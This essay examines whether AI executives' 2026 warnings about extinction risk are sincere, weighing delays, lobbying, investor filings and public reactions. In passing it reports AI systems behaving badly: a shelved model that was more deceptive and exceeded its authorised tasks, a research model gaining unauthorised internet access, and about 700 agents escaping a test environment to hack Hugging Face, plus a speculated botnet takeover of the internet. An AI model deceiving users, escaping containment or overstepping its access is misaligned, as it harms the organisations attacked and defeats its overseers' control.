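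The early documents matter because an insincere postdoctoral researcher had little to gain from discussing dangerous AI in 2013, so the top row is probably closest to Amodei's position then. One of the lower rows may fit better in 2026, when his company was preparing to sell shares to the public, depending on what the warnings have brought the companies in investment and legislation. But an uninformative warning doesn't cancel the older evidence. If the earlier conversation made someone 89 percent confident that Amodei was sincere, they should remain about as confident after a routine warning in 2026, unless they have some other reason to think he has changed his mind.

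The division into sincere and insincere is also too simple. A leader may believe in a danger and still exaggerate it, or mention it only when that is convenient. Altman's omission in front of the Senate would be hard to place in the table.

### Motive and truth

Even proof that a leader's warning is sincere would be only weak evidence that AI is dangerous. To continue the illustration, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the danger is real, and that leaders believe in it 60 percent of the time if it is real and 40 percent of the time if it isn't. A warning that raises the chance of sincerity to 67 percent raises the chance that the danger is real to only 53 percent. Proof that the leader was sincere would raise it to 60 percent. Proof that the leader was lying would lower it to only 40 percent, because a well-informed person's private belief that AI is safe is some evidence that it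 is.

Treating a claim as false because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. A locksmith who says your lock is easy to pick may want to sell you a new one, but the claim may still be true, and you could check by asking someone else to try picking the lock.

In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the profitability of warnings can "tell us a little" about how far to trust chief executives, and that cynicism about them is reasonable. But they argue that whether discussing the danger is profitable has no effect on whether it is real. They ask readers to consider how smart machines would behave, instead of arguing about "the people standing nearby".

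They don't follow this rule consistently. In the same reply they appeal to the late Pope, members of Congress and Lina Khan, who as chair of the Federal Trade Commission guessed in 2023 that there was a 15 percent chance of AI killing everyone. Those are people standing nearby too, and most of them know less about AI than the executives do. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a book to sell, though by their own argument this doesn't make them wrong. The AI industry has spread the story of extinction widely, but their warnings are older than the companies, which makes it hard to accept Philip Ball's view in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the story is one "imposed by the AI industry itself".

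A speaker's motives matter more when the audience can't check the claim. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports that Musk said in September 2026 that when many people from Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them." His argument relies on trusting those people, so it is fair to ask what they gain. Asking about motives is much less useful when outsiders can repeat the experiment behind a claim. Anthropic could reduce suspicion of its motives by publishing more of the evidence that only its employees and a few evaluators have seen.

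Seymour argues about the machines themselves, writing in Jacobin that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. Researchers may find it convenient to describe a model as if it had goals, but in his view this only describes regular behaviour, and the fear of extinction depends on mistaking that description for a real cause. He adds that a model has no subjectivity and doesn't actively persist over time.

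If he is right, that is a reason to doubt some stories about AI takeover, whoever tells them. But a chess program has no subjectivity either, and it still finds ways to stop its opponent from winning. AI companies now run models as agents that keep notes, use computers and work on one task for days, so the point about persistence is weaker than it was for a chatbot. Experiments on how such agents behave can help show whether they will resist correction or seek power, which can't be inferred from the motives of the people who sell them.

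## What the companies did: fundraising, lobbying and delayed releases

Old emails and transcripts can show what company leaders believed before they had anything to sell. Their later choices, worth billions of dollars, may show how seriously they take their own warnings. Economists call an act a costly signal if it requires a sacrifice that a sincere person would accept and an insincere one usually wouldn't. Delaying a profitable model because it might be dangerous could be such a signal.

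Like a warning, even a costly delay is weak evidence of a leader's sincerity if it is also good for business, because insincere leaders would then delay too. Outsiders also need a way to check that the delay happened, because a company can announce a fake one without giving anything up.

| Act in 2026 | What it cost | What outsiders could check | Why a purely commercial company might do it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
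| Anthropic restricts its Mythos model (spring) | Sales to everyone else | That they couldn't buy it | Liability, scarce computing power, prestige |
| OpenAI pauses training (July to October) | Days or weeks of training | Very little | To fix a security failure |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | An October launch | That no launch took place | Customers don't want a deceptive product |
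| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | At least six weeks on its next model | Very little so far | To protect its trade secrets |
| Anthropic refuses two military uses of Claude (early in the year) | Government business and goodwill | Nearly everything | To please staff and some customers |

### Models held back

Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. This gave them a chance to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. It is hard to say how much money Anthropic gave up, since a company short of computing power has to ration its best model anyway. The restriction also made the model look formidable. People had complained that withholding GPT-2 did the same, and that model turned out to be fairly harmless. The worry about Mythos looks better founded, because by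 July models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a finished model is expensive, but the decision is weak evidence of whether OpenAI was thinking of safety or quality. Even a company that had never thought about extinction would hesitate to sell an assistant that lies to customers and exceeds its instructions.

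OpenAI's training pauses have a similar weakness, because they are better evidence that something had gone wrong than of anyone's motives. A chemical plant shuts down after a leak even if its owner cares only about profit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August, and it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model got unauthorised access to the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies.

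### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay is a better signal than OpenAI's pauses because Anthropic had no leak to fix. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve its models to work such as alignment.

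The delay had two main purposes. One was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them has the model. Amodei has good reasons to worry about a hostile government stealing them, but they are also Anthropic's most valuable property, and any company would guard them. The other purpose was to improve the model's alignment, which is harder to explain commercially, though better-behaved models also sell better.

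Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October. If the next model would have raised that by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost roughly $1.9 billion in revenue. That is a lot of money, though Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The delay didn't affect the models the company already sells.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues while the big training run waits, so Anthropic can find better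 methods and begin in January with a better plan.

Both could be right. Customers might get the next model six weeks late, which would hurt the company in a close race, while dangerous capabilities arrive only a few days later than they otherwise would have. The delay could then be evidence of Amodei's sincerity even if it made hardly anyone safer.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. This could do more than the six-week delay. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this promise throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the wait would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock used the same group's model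 and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They point out that Amodei had argued in September for gaining "an extra year or two".

The mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström says he should have written 85 instead of 50. To be generous, he assumes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous systems. With a 14-day wait for each, the total delay would be 12 weeks.

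Outsiders also have trouble telling whether the delay is real. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake delay announced so publicly. That is plausible, but it relies on employees who own shares in the company. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. If they could confirm how the company used its computers in December, the delay would be a much better signal.

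### The promise Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. It said that stopping alone would let less careful competitors set the pace of development, and it has held that position since. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reports that Anthropic wanted the leading companies to slow down together and have a credible way to show that they had. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in the article, didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down.

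Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, but all of them would prefer that everyone slow down. A sincere leader in this position would ask for rules that bind everybody and keep racing until they exist, but so would a leader who wanted to look responsible without losing money. Continued racing is therefore only weak evidence against Amodei's sincerity.

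A LessWrong commenter who defended Anthropic illustrated the reasoning with hypothetical numbers. Suppose things go well 80 percent of the time if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first, and 60 percent of the time if a competitor does. If Anthropic has an even chance of winning the race, staying in gives a 70 percent chance of a good outcome, compared with 60 percent if it stops. But this assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. If competition from Anthropic makes everyone hurry and lowers both figures by 10 percentage points, staying in no longer improves the odds. If it lowers them by 15, a good outcome is more likely if Anthropic quits.

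Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". His answer is what he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices put pressure on other companies to copy them. He admits in a footnote that this still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Zvi Mowshowitz emphasizes that admission in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) because it means Anthropic could fall back to second place and keep some of its influence. He also thinks even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate, so getting everyone to copy them would do too little good to justify a faster race.

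The delay in November was a unilateral slowdown, but it doesn't make up for Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise of unilateral pauses. A promise with set conditions would require the company to stop even at an inconvenient moment, and outsiders could point out if it didn't. Amodei now writes that Anthropic would stop "if we ever came to believe differently" about whether AI can be built safely. That leaves the judgement to him and his colleagues, who have more to lose from stopping than almost anyone else.

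### The draft bill and the public essay

On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the Frontier Act, the main AI bill already in Congress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that the draft was stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but that it would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording about state laws, which it called "not precise enough", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

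Six weeks later, Amodei's essay proposed something tougher.

| Subject | Draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests the models | Evaluators need no licence | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| Blocking a dangerous model | Government must show a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Government can block models that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process |
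| State laws | Overrides some of them | States free to go further "in most areas" |

The draft counts against Anthropic here, because a text that a company circulates privately among lawmakers is usually better evidence of what it wants than an essay for the public. But it fits badly with the version of the marketing charge that says companies use fear to shut out competitors. A company with that aim would ask for expensive licences and strict approval. This draft asked for fairly light federal rules and protection from some state laws. Large companies in many industries ask for the same things, usually without warning of a catastrophe.

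Anthropic's conduct may have an innocent explanation. Amodei has long said that governments should begin with limited rules, and a modest bill had a better chance in the Congress of October 2026. Democrats then won both houses in November, which made a stronger law more likely. But a company that was only following the politics, or was embarrassed by a leak, would have moved in the same direction. The bill that Anthropic's lobbyists support in 2027 will be better evidence than either document.

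Anthropic and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have also funded opposing sides in elections. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman is a backer of Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million and campaigns for a single, light national framework instead of separate state laws. He gave as an individual, but on 30 November he and Altman published a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). People who feared superintelligence would not usually fund a campaign against laws in the states most likely to regulate it, unless they expected Congress to regulate it better.

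Anthropic's $20 million donation fits its warnings more closely, but it was only about 0.014 percent of the $141 billion the company has raised from investors.

### What Anthropic tells investors

On 26 October Anthropic filed an S-1, the document that American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. In it, the company warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The section on risks is 69,800 words long, four and a half times the length of the one in Meta's filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in the history of such filings.

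The S-1 warnings are still weak evidence of sincerity. Investors who lose money can sue over a risk that the company failed to mention, so companies list every danger they can think of. A lawyer who didn't believe AI could cause extinction would have included that risk too.

Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic had played down the danger. He found that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company. This counts against the idea that talk of extinction is a pitch to investors, because the S-1 was the most important sales document Anthropic had ever written and the company wrote little about extinction in it. The size of the opportunity was the part that might excite an investor, and Anthropic could promote that without frightening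 anybody. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company had boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to write a second prospectus for the public. The law doesn't require one, so a company that published it would send a better signal than Anthropic did with its IPO filing.

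The business plan is harder to square with the warnings than the risk section is. By Mowshowitz's reading, the plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic says it will lose to its competitors without it. Amodei's November essay calls "full" self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding, "dangerous and ill-advised". He can reconcile this with the plan by saying that he wants a great deal of automation but not the last part of it. But there is no agreement on where that part begins, and the company's investors have been told that moving toward it is how the company will make money. Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about ten years of revenue at October's rate. A company that thought it might soon have to stop for a year or two would normally be wary of such contracts.

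Anthropic's founders can't easily blame their shareholders for any of this. A trust whose members may not directly hold company stock elects most of the board, and the seven founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The founders could therefore accept large losses for the sake of safety, and investors could do little to stop them. The arrangement also gives seven people enormous power over a technology that Amodei says could help someone seize power. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which weakens the suspicion that they are motivated by money. But they can keep the vote after giving the shares away, so the pledge doesn't address the suspicion that they want to be in charge.

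### Whether the warnings brought in money or staff

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise added roughly $190 billion to the company's value. If the announcement caused even 1 percent of that rise, shareholders gained about as much as the delay might cost in revenue, so the signal cost them nothing on balance.

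But soon after trading opened that morning, with the shares already up almost 9 percent, the Chinese financial site 金融界 pointed to rumours that Anthropic's November revenue had been better than expected. Its report, *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), also cited an analyst who predicted growth of about 10 percent in a month. It didn't mention the delay. Good revenue is a more familiar reason for a share price to rise than a decision to delay building the next product. At most, the day's trading shows that investors didn't punish Anthropic severely for the announcement.

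Sales give even less support to the marketing theory. Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45 percent from the previous one. Even so, the company's growth had slowed. Mowshowitz attributes this to customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, buyers were comparing products. Amodei's September essay came out about two weeks before the quarter ended, so the figures can't show its effect on later sales.

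Quartz called the timing of Amodei's January essay "marketing-grade" because Anthropic updated Claude on the same day. AI companies update their products so often that an essay published on almost any day would prompt the same remark.

The best evidence that a reputation for caution benefits a company is Amodei's account of recruitment. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice there. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and extremely expensive, so attracting them this way is a large commercial benefit. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. What attracts recruits may also be changing as the company gets richer. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees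 Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, reports that Amodei worried that new hires weren't there for the mission.

If safe conduct attracts good staff, a selfish company would behave safely too, so safe conduct is harder to use as a test of motive. This isn't a problem for Amodei's race to the top, which is supposed to work even on companies that care only about winning, because a useful safeguard is still in place if a company copied it for selfish reasons.

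### Political costs

The clearest loss came from a dispute with the American military. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to Fortune, Anthropic listed the Pentagon among the dangers it disclosed to investors in its S-1. The refusal matched Amodei's warning that autonomous weapons and automated surveillance could let a government make its rule permanent. It was also public, and it antagonized a very powerful customer. A purely commercial company might have expected a refusal to win some favor with its staff and the public, but most would probably have agreed to the military's terms.

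Other costs are harder to connect to the warnings. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and the company told investors that the inquiry could be expensive and could change how it designs its models. The companies' honesty about dangerous incidents may have hurt them by giving investigators something to examine. But the incidents themselves would give a regulator enough reason to act, and the companies didn't choose the inquiry, so they can't claim credit for its cost.

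### Critics who fear the technology

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". In 2023, Amodei had signed the organisation's one-sentence warning about extinction. The new statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also says the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, despite having weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving rules.

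More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the mathematician Peter Scholze, Nate Soares, who thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, a founder who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. They can't all have had the same complaint. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could object that Anthropic seeks power by frightening people, while Soares could object to the company building the technology he fears.

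The organisers believe the warnings and criticise Anthropic for not acting on them, which is nearly the opposite of dismissing the warnings as hype. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) states this criticism in its title. Two of the accusations are well supported, since the company dropped its commitment to pause and circulated a bill that would have overridden state laws. Whether Anthropic is "self-serving" is a matter of interpretation, and the claim that it isn't safe depends on the standard used. Its competitors are in the same race, but the organisers say they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company.

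Investors don't seem to have been put off. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day in the largest first sale of shares on record.

### How much conduct can reveal about motive

Conduct shows what a leader will give up in a given situation, but it reveals less about his motives. A leader who expects catastrophe unless his own company wins and one who just wants to win would both raise as much money as possible, hire the best researchers and ask the government to restrain everyone equally. They would act differently only when safety required giving up the lead for good, which no frontier company has yet done. The refusal to the Pentagon makes it hard to believe that Amodei cares only about revenue, but it is just as hard to believe that he puts caution before everything else, given the $800 billion in computing contracts.

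Inferring one person's beliefs from the acts of a company with thousands of employees is also risky. At OpenAI, Jain's team found a model unfit for release while the company's president was funding a campaign against state regulation. Both are in some sense OpenAI's conduct, but they suggest different beliefs about AI's risks.

Amodei has said that he will extend the delay in January if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety. Starting on time would reveal little about his sincerity, because the safety work may have gone well. But very few insincere leaders would keep Anthropic's computers idle, with outside evaluators confirming it, if a competitor released a much better model over the winter and customers began to leave.

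## September 2026: what happened when the warnings reached a mass audience

Researchers at AI companies had discussed the odds of human extinction for years, mostly with one another. In September 2026 a resignation brought the subject to a far larger audience, and company leaders, politicians and pollsters responded within days.

### A resignation and a reply

Jacob Coxon, 27, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On the evening of 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the researchers worked under, though he didn't say it was fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He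 said the researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

Coxon expected people to call his warning a marketing stunt and denied that it was one. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, quotes him as saying many executives choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. Outsiders can't check what he heard in private, but he had little commercial reason to invent it because he was leaving the industry.

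The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he personally put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He considers the risk from existing models low but worries about later systems that could improve themselves.

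The 10 percent estimate is Hubinger's, and he still worked at Anthropic when he gave it, though people sometimes credit it to Coxon, the researcher who resigned. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which was about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered the ten years to September 2036. Jensen Huang told CBS that month that there was no chance of the world ending by 2030. This contradicted Coxon more than Hubinger, who could in principle put all of his 10 percent after 2030.

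Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By 13 September they had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). One person can view a post several times, so the audience was probably smaller than these numbers. Axios thought Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive". That seems plausible, because the public had heard from worried former employees before, but a serving manager rarely agrees in public that his company may help to kill everyone.

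Senator Bernie Sanders said on 9 September that he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the Treasury, called for an international treaty.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

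Amodei said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI. He feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face while trying to complete the test, according to ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he thought a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could have caused a catastrophe, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

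His plan had three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in much the same way.
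2. Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which lets outsiders check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down. That step does not itself slow development, and in the essay Anthropic did not promise to slow down on its own.

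Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023, when campaigners called for a pause. He thought nobody could have used the extra time well, because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers much more, and he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

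This argument is reasonable about research but weaker about politics. Amodei writes that a slowdown would also give society more time to deliberate. Extra time would have helped legislatures in 2023 too, and they usually need years to act.

The essay is plainer than the one he published in January. He says he wants AI's benefits soon partly because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also complains that people have accused Anthropic of "doomerism", a label he had applied to others eight months earlier.

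### A warning with a deadline

Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one at Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that obey one controller. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unlike most warnings about AI, this one has a specific window, from 12 March to 12 September 2027.

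The time horizon that METR measures has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about 3-fold in six months and 10-fold in twelve. Amodei's warning therefore roughly implies that agents able to handle tasks 3 to 10 times as long could do what the summer's swarm could not. Still, taking over the entire internet is a lot to expect, since the largest botnets so far have held millions of machines and billions are online.

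If no swarm has attacked the internet by September 2027, that wouldn't prove Amodei wrong, because he was describing what a swarm could do and assumed it would be about as misaligned as OpenAI's. Companies might have fixed the misalignment or kept such a swarm off the internet. Evaluators could test the capability directly by setting the best available agents loose in an isolated network of ordinary computers and counting how many machines they seize and keep while human defenders try to remove them. If the agents of September 2027 can't hold even a tenth of the network, Amodei's warning was much too early. If they take nearly all of it, he was right about the capability, even if nothing bad has happened outside the test.

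### What other leaders said

That weekend, Altman wrote that companies should start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation. He said pacing AI development doesn't mean stopping, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7 Los Angeles. He also acknowledged that AI could go "very badly". Musk pointed to a 2014 post in which he said AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

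CBS broadcast an interview with Amodei on 13 September. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him saying "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. He presumably meant that companies had played the risks down, whereas people who call the warnings hype accuse companies of exaggerating them. That reading fits Coxon's account of executives who sound calmer in public than in private. But the remark also gives listeners a reason to distrust everyone in the industry, including Amodei, who has worked in it for twelve years.

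On 14 September, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Huang gave his estimate of zero around the same time, but he accepted that concerns about AI safety were legitimate. Neither rejection seems to have made Altman or Amodei speak more cautiously. On 23 September, both urged world leaders to work together on governing AI (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*).

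### What "10 percent" means

Much of the argument was about Hubinger's 10% figure. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), a software engineer, thinks most people who hear it from the head of alignment science at Anthropic take it for an expert estimate based on evidence. Researchers use such numbers to express a subjective credence, or how strongly they believe something. Gold objects that Hubinger's figure is not based on any data or model. During the pandemic, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. He adds that Hubinger only graduated from college in 2019.

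Hubinger's 10 percent estimate is much less stable than one based on a long record. It summarizes his own judgement, and a single good argument or experiment might move it to 3 percent or 30 percent. If an aircraft had crashed on 100 of its last 1,000 flights, an engineer could also put the chance of a crash at 10 percent, but one more safe flight would hardly change her estimate.

Axios similarly asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety saying before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company still doesn't know how to make it safe. Axios says almost nobody would tolerate that in ordinary life, but inside an AI lab the number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

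The uncertainty isn't very reassuring, though. A passenger should stay off a plane if its engineers have no idea whether it will crash, just as she should if past crashes showed it was dangerous. If Hubinger believes his estimate, he should want precautions as strict as those for a measured risk of the same size. Other people can reasonably treat the estimate as one well-informed person's opinion.

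Gold wants AI researchers to keep warning the public but leave out the probabilities. That would prevent one misunderstanding but create another, because "AI could kill everyone" might mean a chance of one in a million or one in two. Listeners would have to guess the number, and Americans' guesses about extinction vary enormously depending on how pollsters ask. Researchers could instead give the number, say it is a personal judgement, and add how widely their colleagues disagree.

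Hubinger wrote "I personally think", but Maxwell's headline omitted that qualification and stated that an Anthropic researcher "says there's 10% chance". Someone who read only the headline would probably have thought Anthropic had calculated the figure. Her article also begins by adding the condition "without proper safeguards", which doesn't appear in the post she quotes.

### Alarm, blunder or advertisement

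Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications disaster for Anthropic or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before an IPO that could value the company at $2 trillion. It also reported that people outside the industry increasingly heard the warnings as a safety alarm.

The simplest explanation is that Hubinger wrote what he thought. The marketing theory doesn't fit well, because a company trying to impress investors by frightening them about its product would hardly have him add that it had no plan for making the product safe. The theory that he blundered doesn't fit well either, because Amodei sided with Coxon within days and did nothing to distance the company from the alarm.

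Most of the public doesn't seem to see the warnings as marketing. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults that month, in which 26 percent said AI leaders were warning about the risk to humanity as a marketing stunt. Yet in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74 percent had little or no trust in those leaders. If both polls describe the same public, at least 48 percent of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies but don't call their warnings a stunt. These views are consistent, since someone can think both that a company is untrustworthy and that its product is dangerous.

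Some critics used the warnings to argue against the companies. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes that argument in its title and asks why society gives "ruthless private companies" such power. Others repeated the older complaint that the warnings are a distraction. *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (Albergotti, 2026) argued that people who blindly believe talk of extinction will miss real risks, such as economic upheaval.

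### The case that the discussion was irresponsible

The writer Andrew Sharp thinks anxiety about AI is rational but the conversation after Coxon's post was absurd. In *Some of All Fears* (2026), he complains that AI leaders amplify every piece of evidence that seems to confirm their fears. He finds it understandable that people too busy with jobs and families to notice this pattern are frightened. He would treat people at frontier AI companies as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong", with social and financial incentives of their own. He also criticizes them as "profoundly secular", while other critics accuse the same people of founding a religion.

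Sharp has specific reasons for calm. Making a biological weapon is difficult in practice, and launching a nuclear missile requires several people to act. Most large companies and financial institutions keep offline backups, so an attack couldn't wipe out all their records. He accepts that agents may one day escape and roam the internet, scamming people for money to keep running, but doubts that they would have malicious plans or that humans would be helpless against them.

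These objections are useful because people can check them, but they don't all answer the fear he is addressing. Backups would let a bank restore its records, but customers might have no access to their money while it did so, and a botnet mostly hijacks machines that have no such protection. Making a biological weapon is difficult, but Amodei expects AI to make it easier. Sauvik Das, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that the hype about extinction was out of proportion to its likelihood, but he also thought there was a real risk that AI would help a malicious person make a biological agent.

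Sharp also argues that Amodei has raised false alarms before. He cites three warnings that came before the botnet one: OpenAI's fears about GPT-2, the prediction that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs, and Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe. Only the GPT-2 warning, from 2019, has clearly turned out to be exaggerated, and the other two are still unresolved. One exaggerated warning is a reason to be somewhat sceptical of the botnet warning, but not to ignore it.

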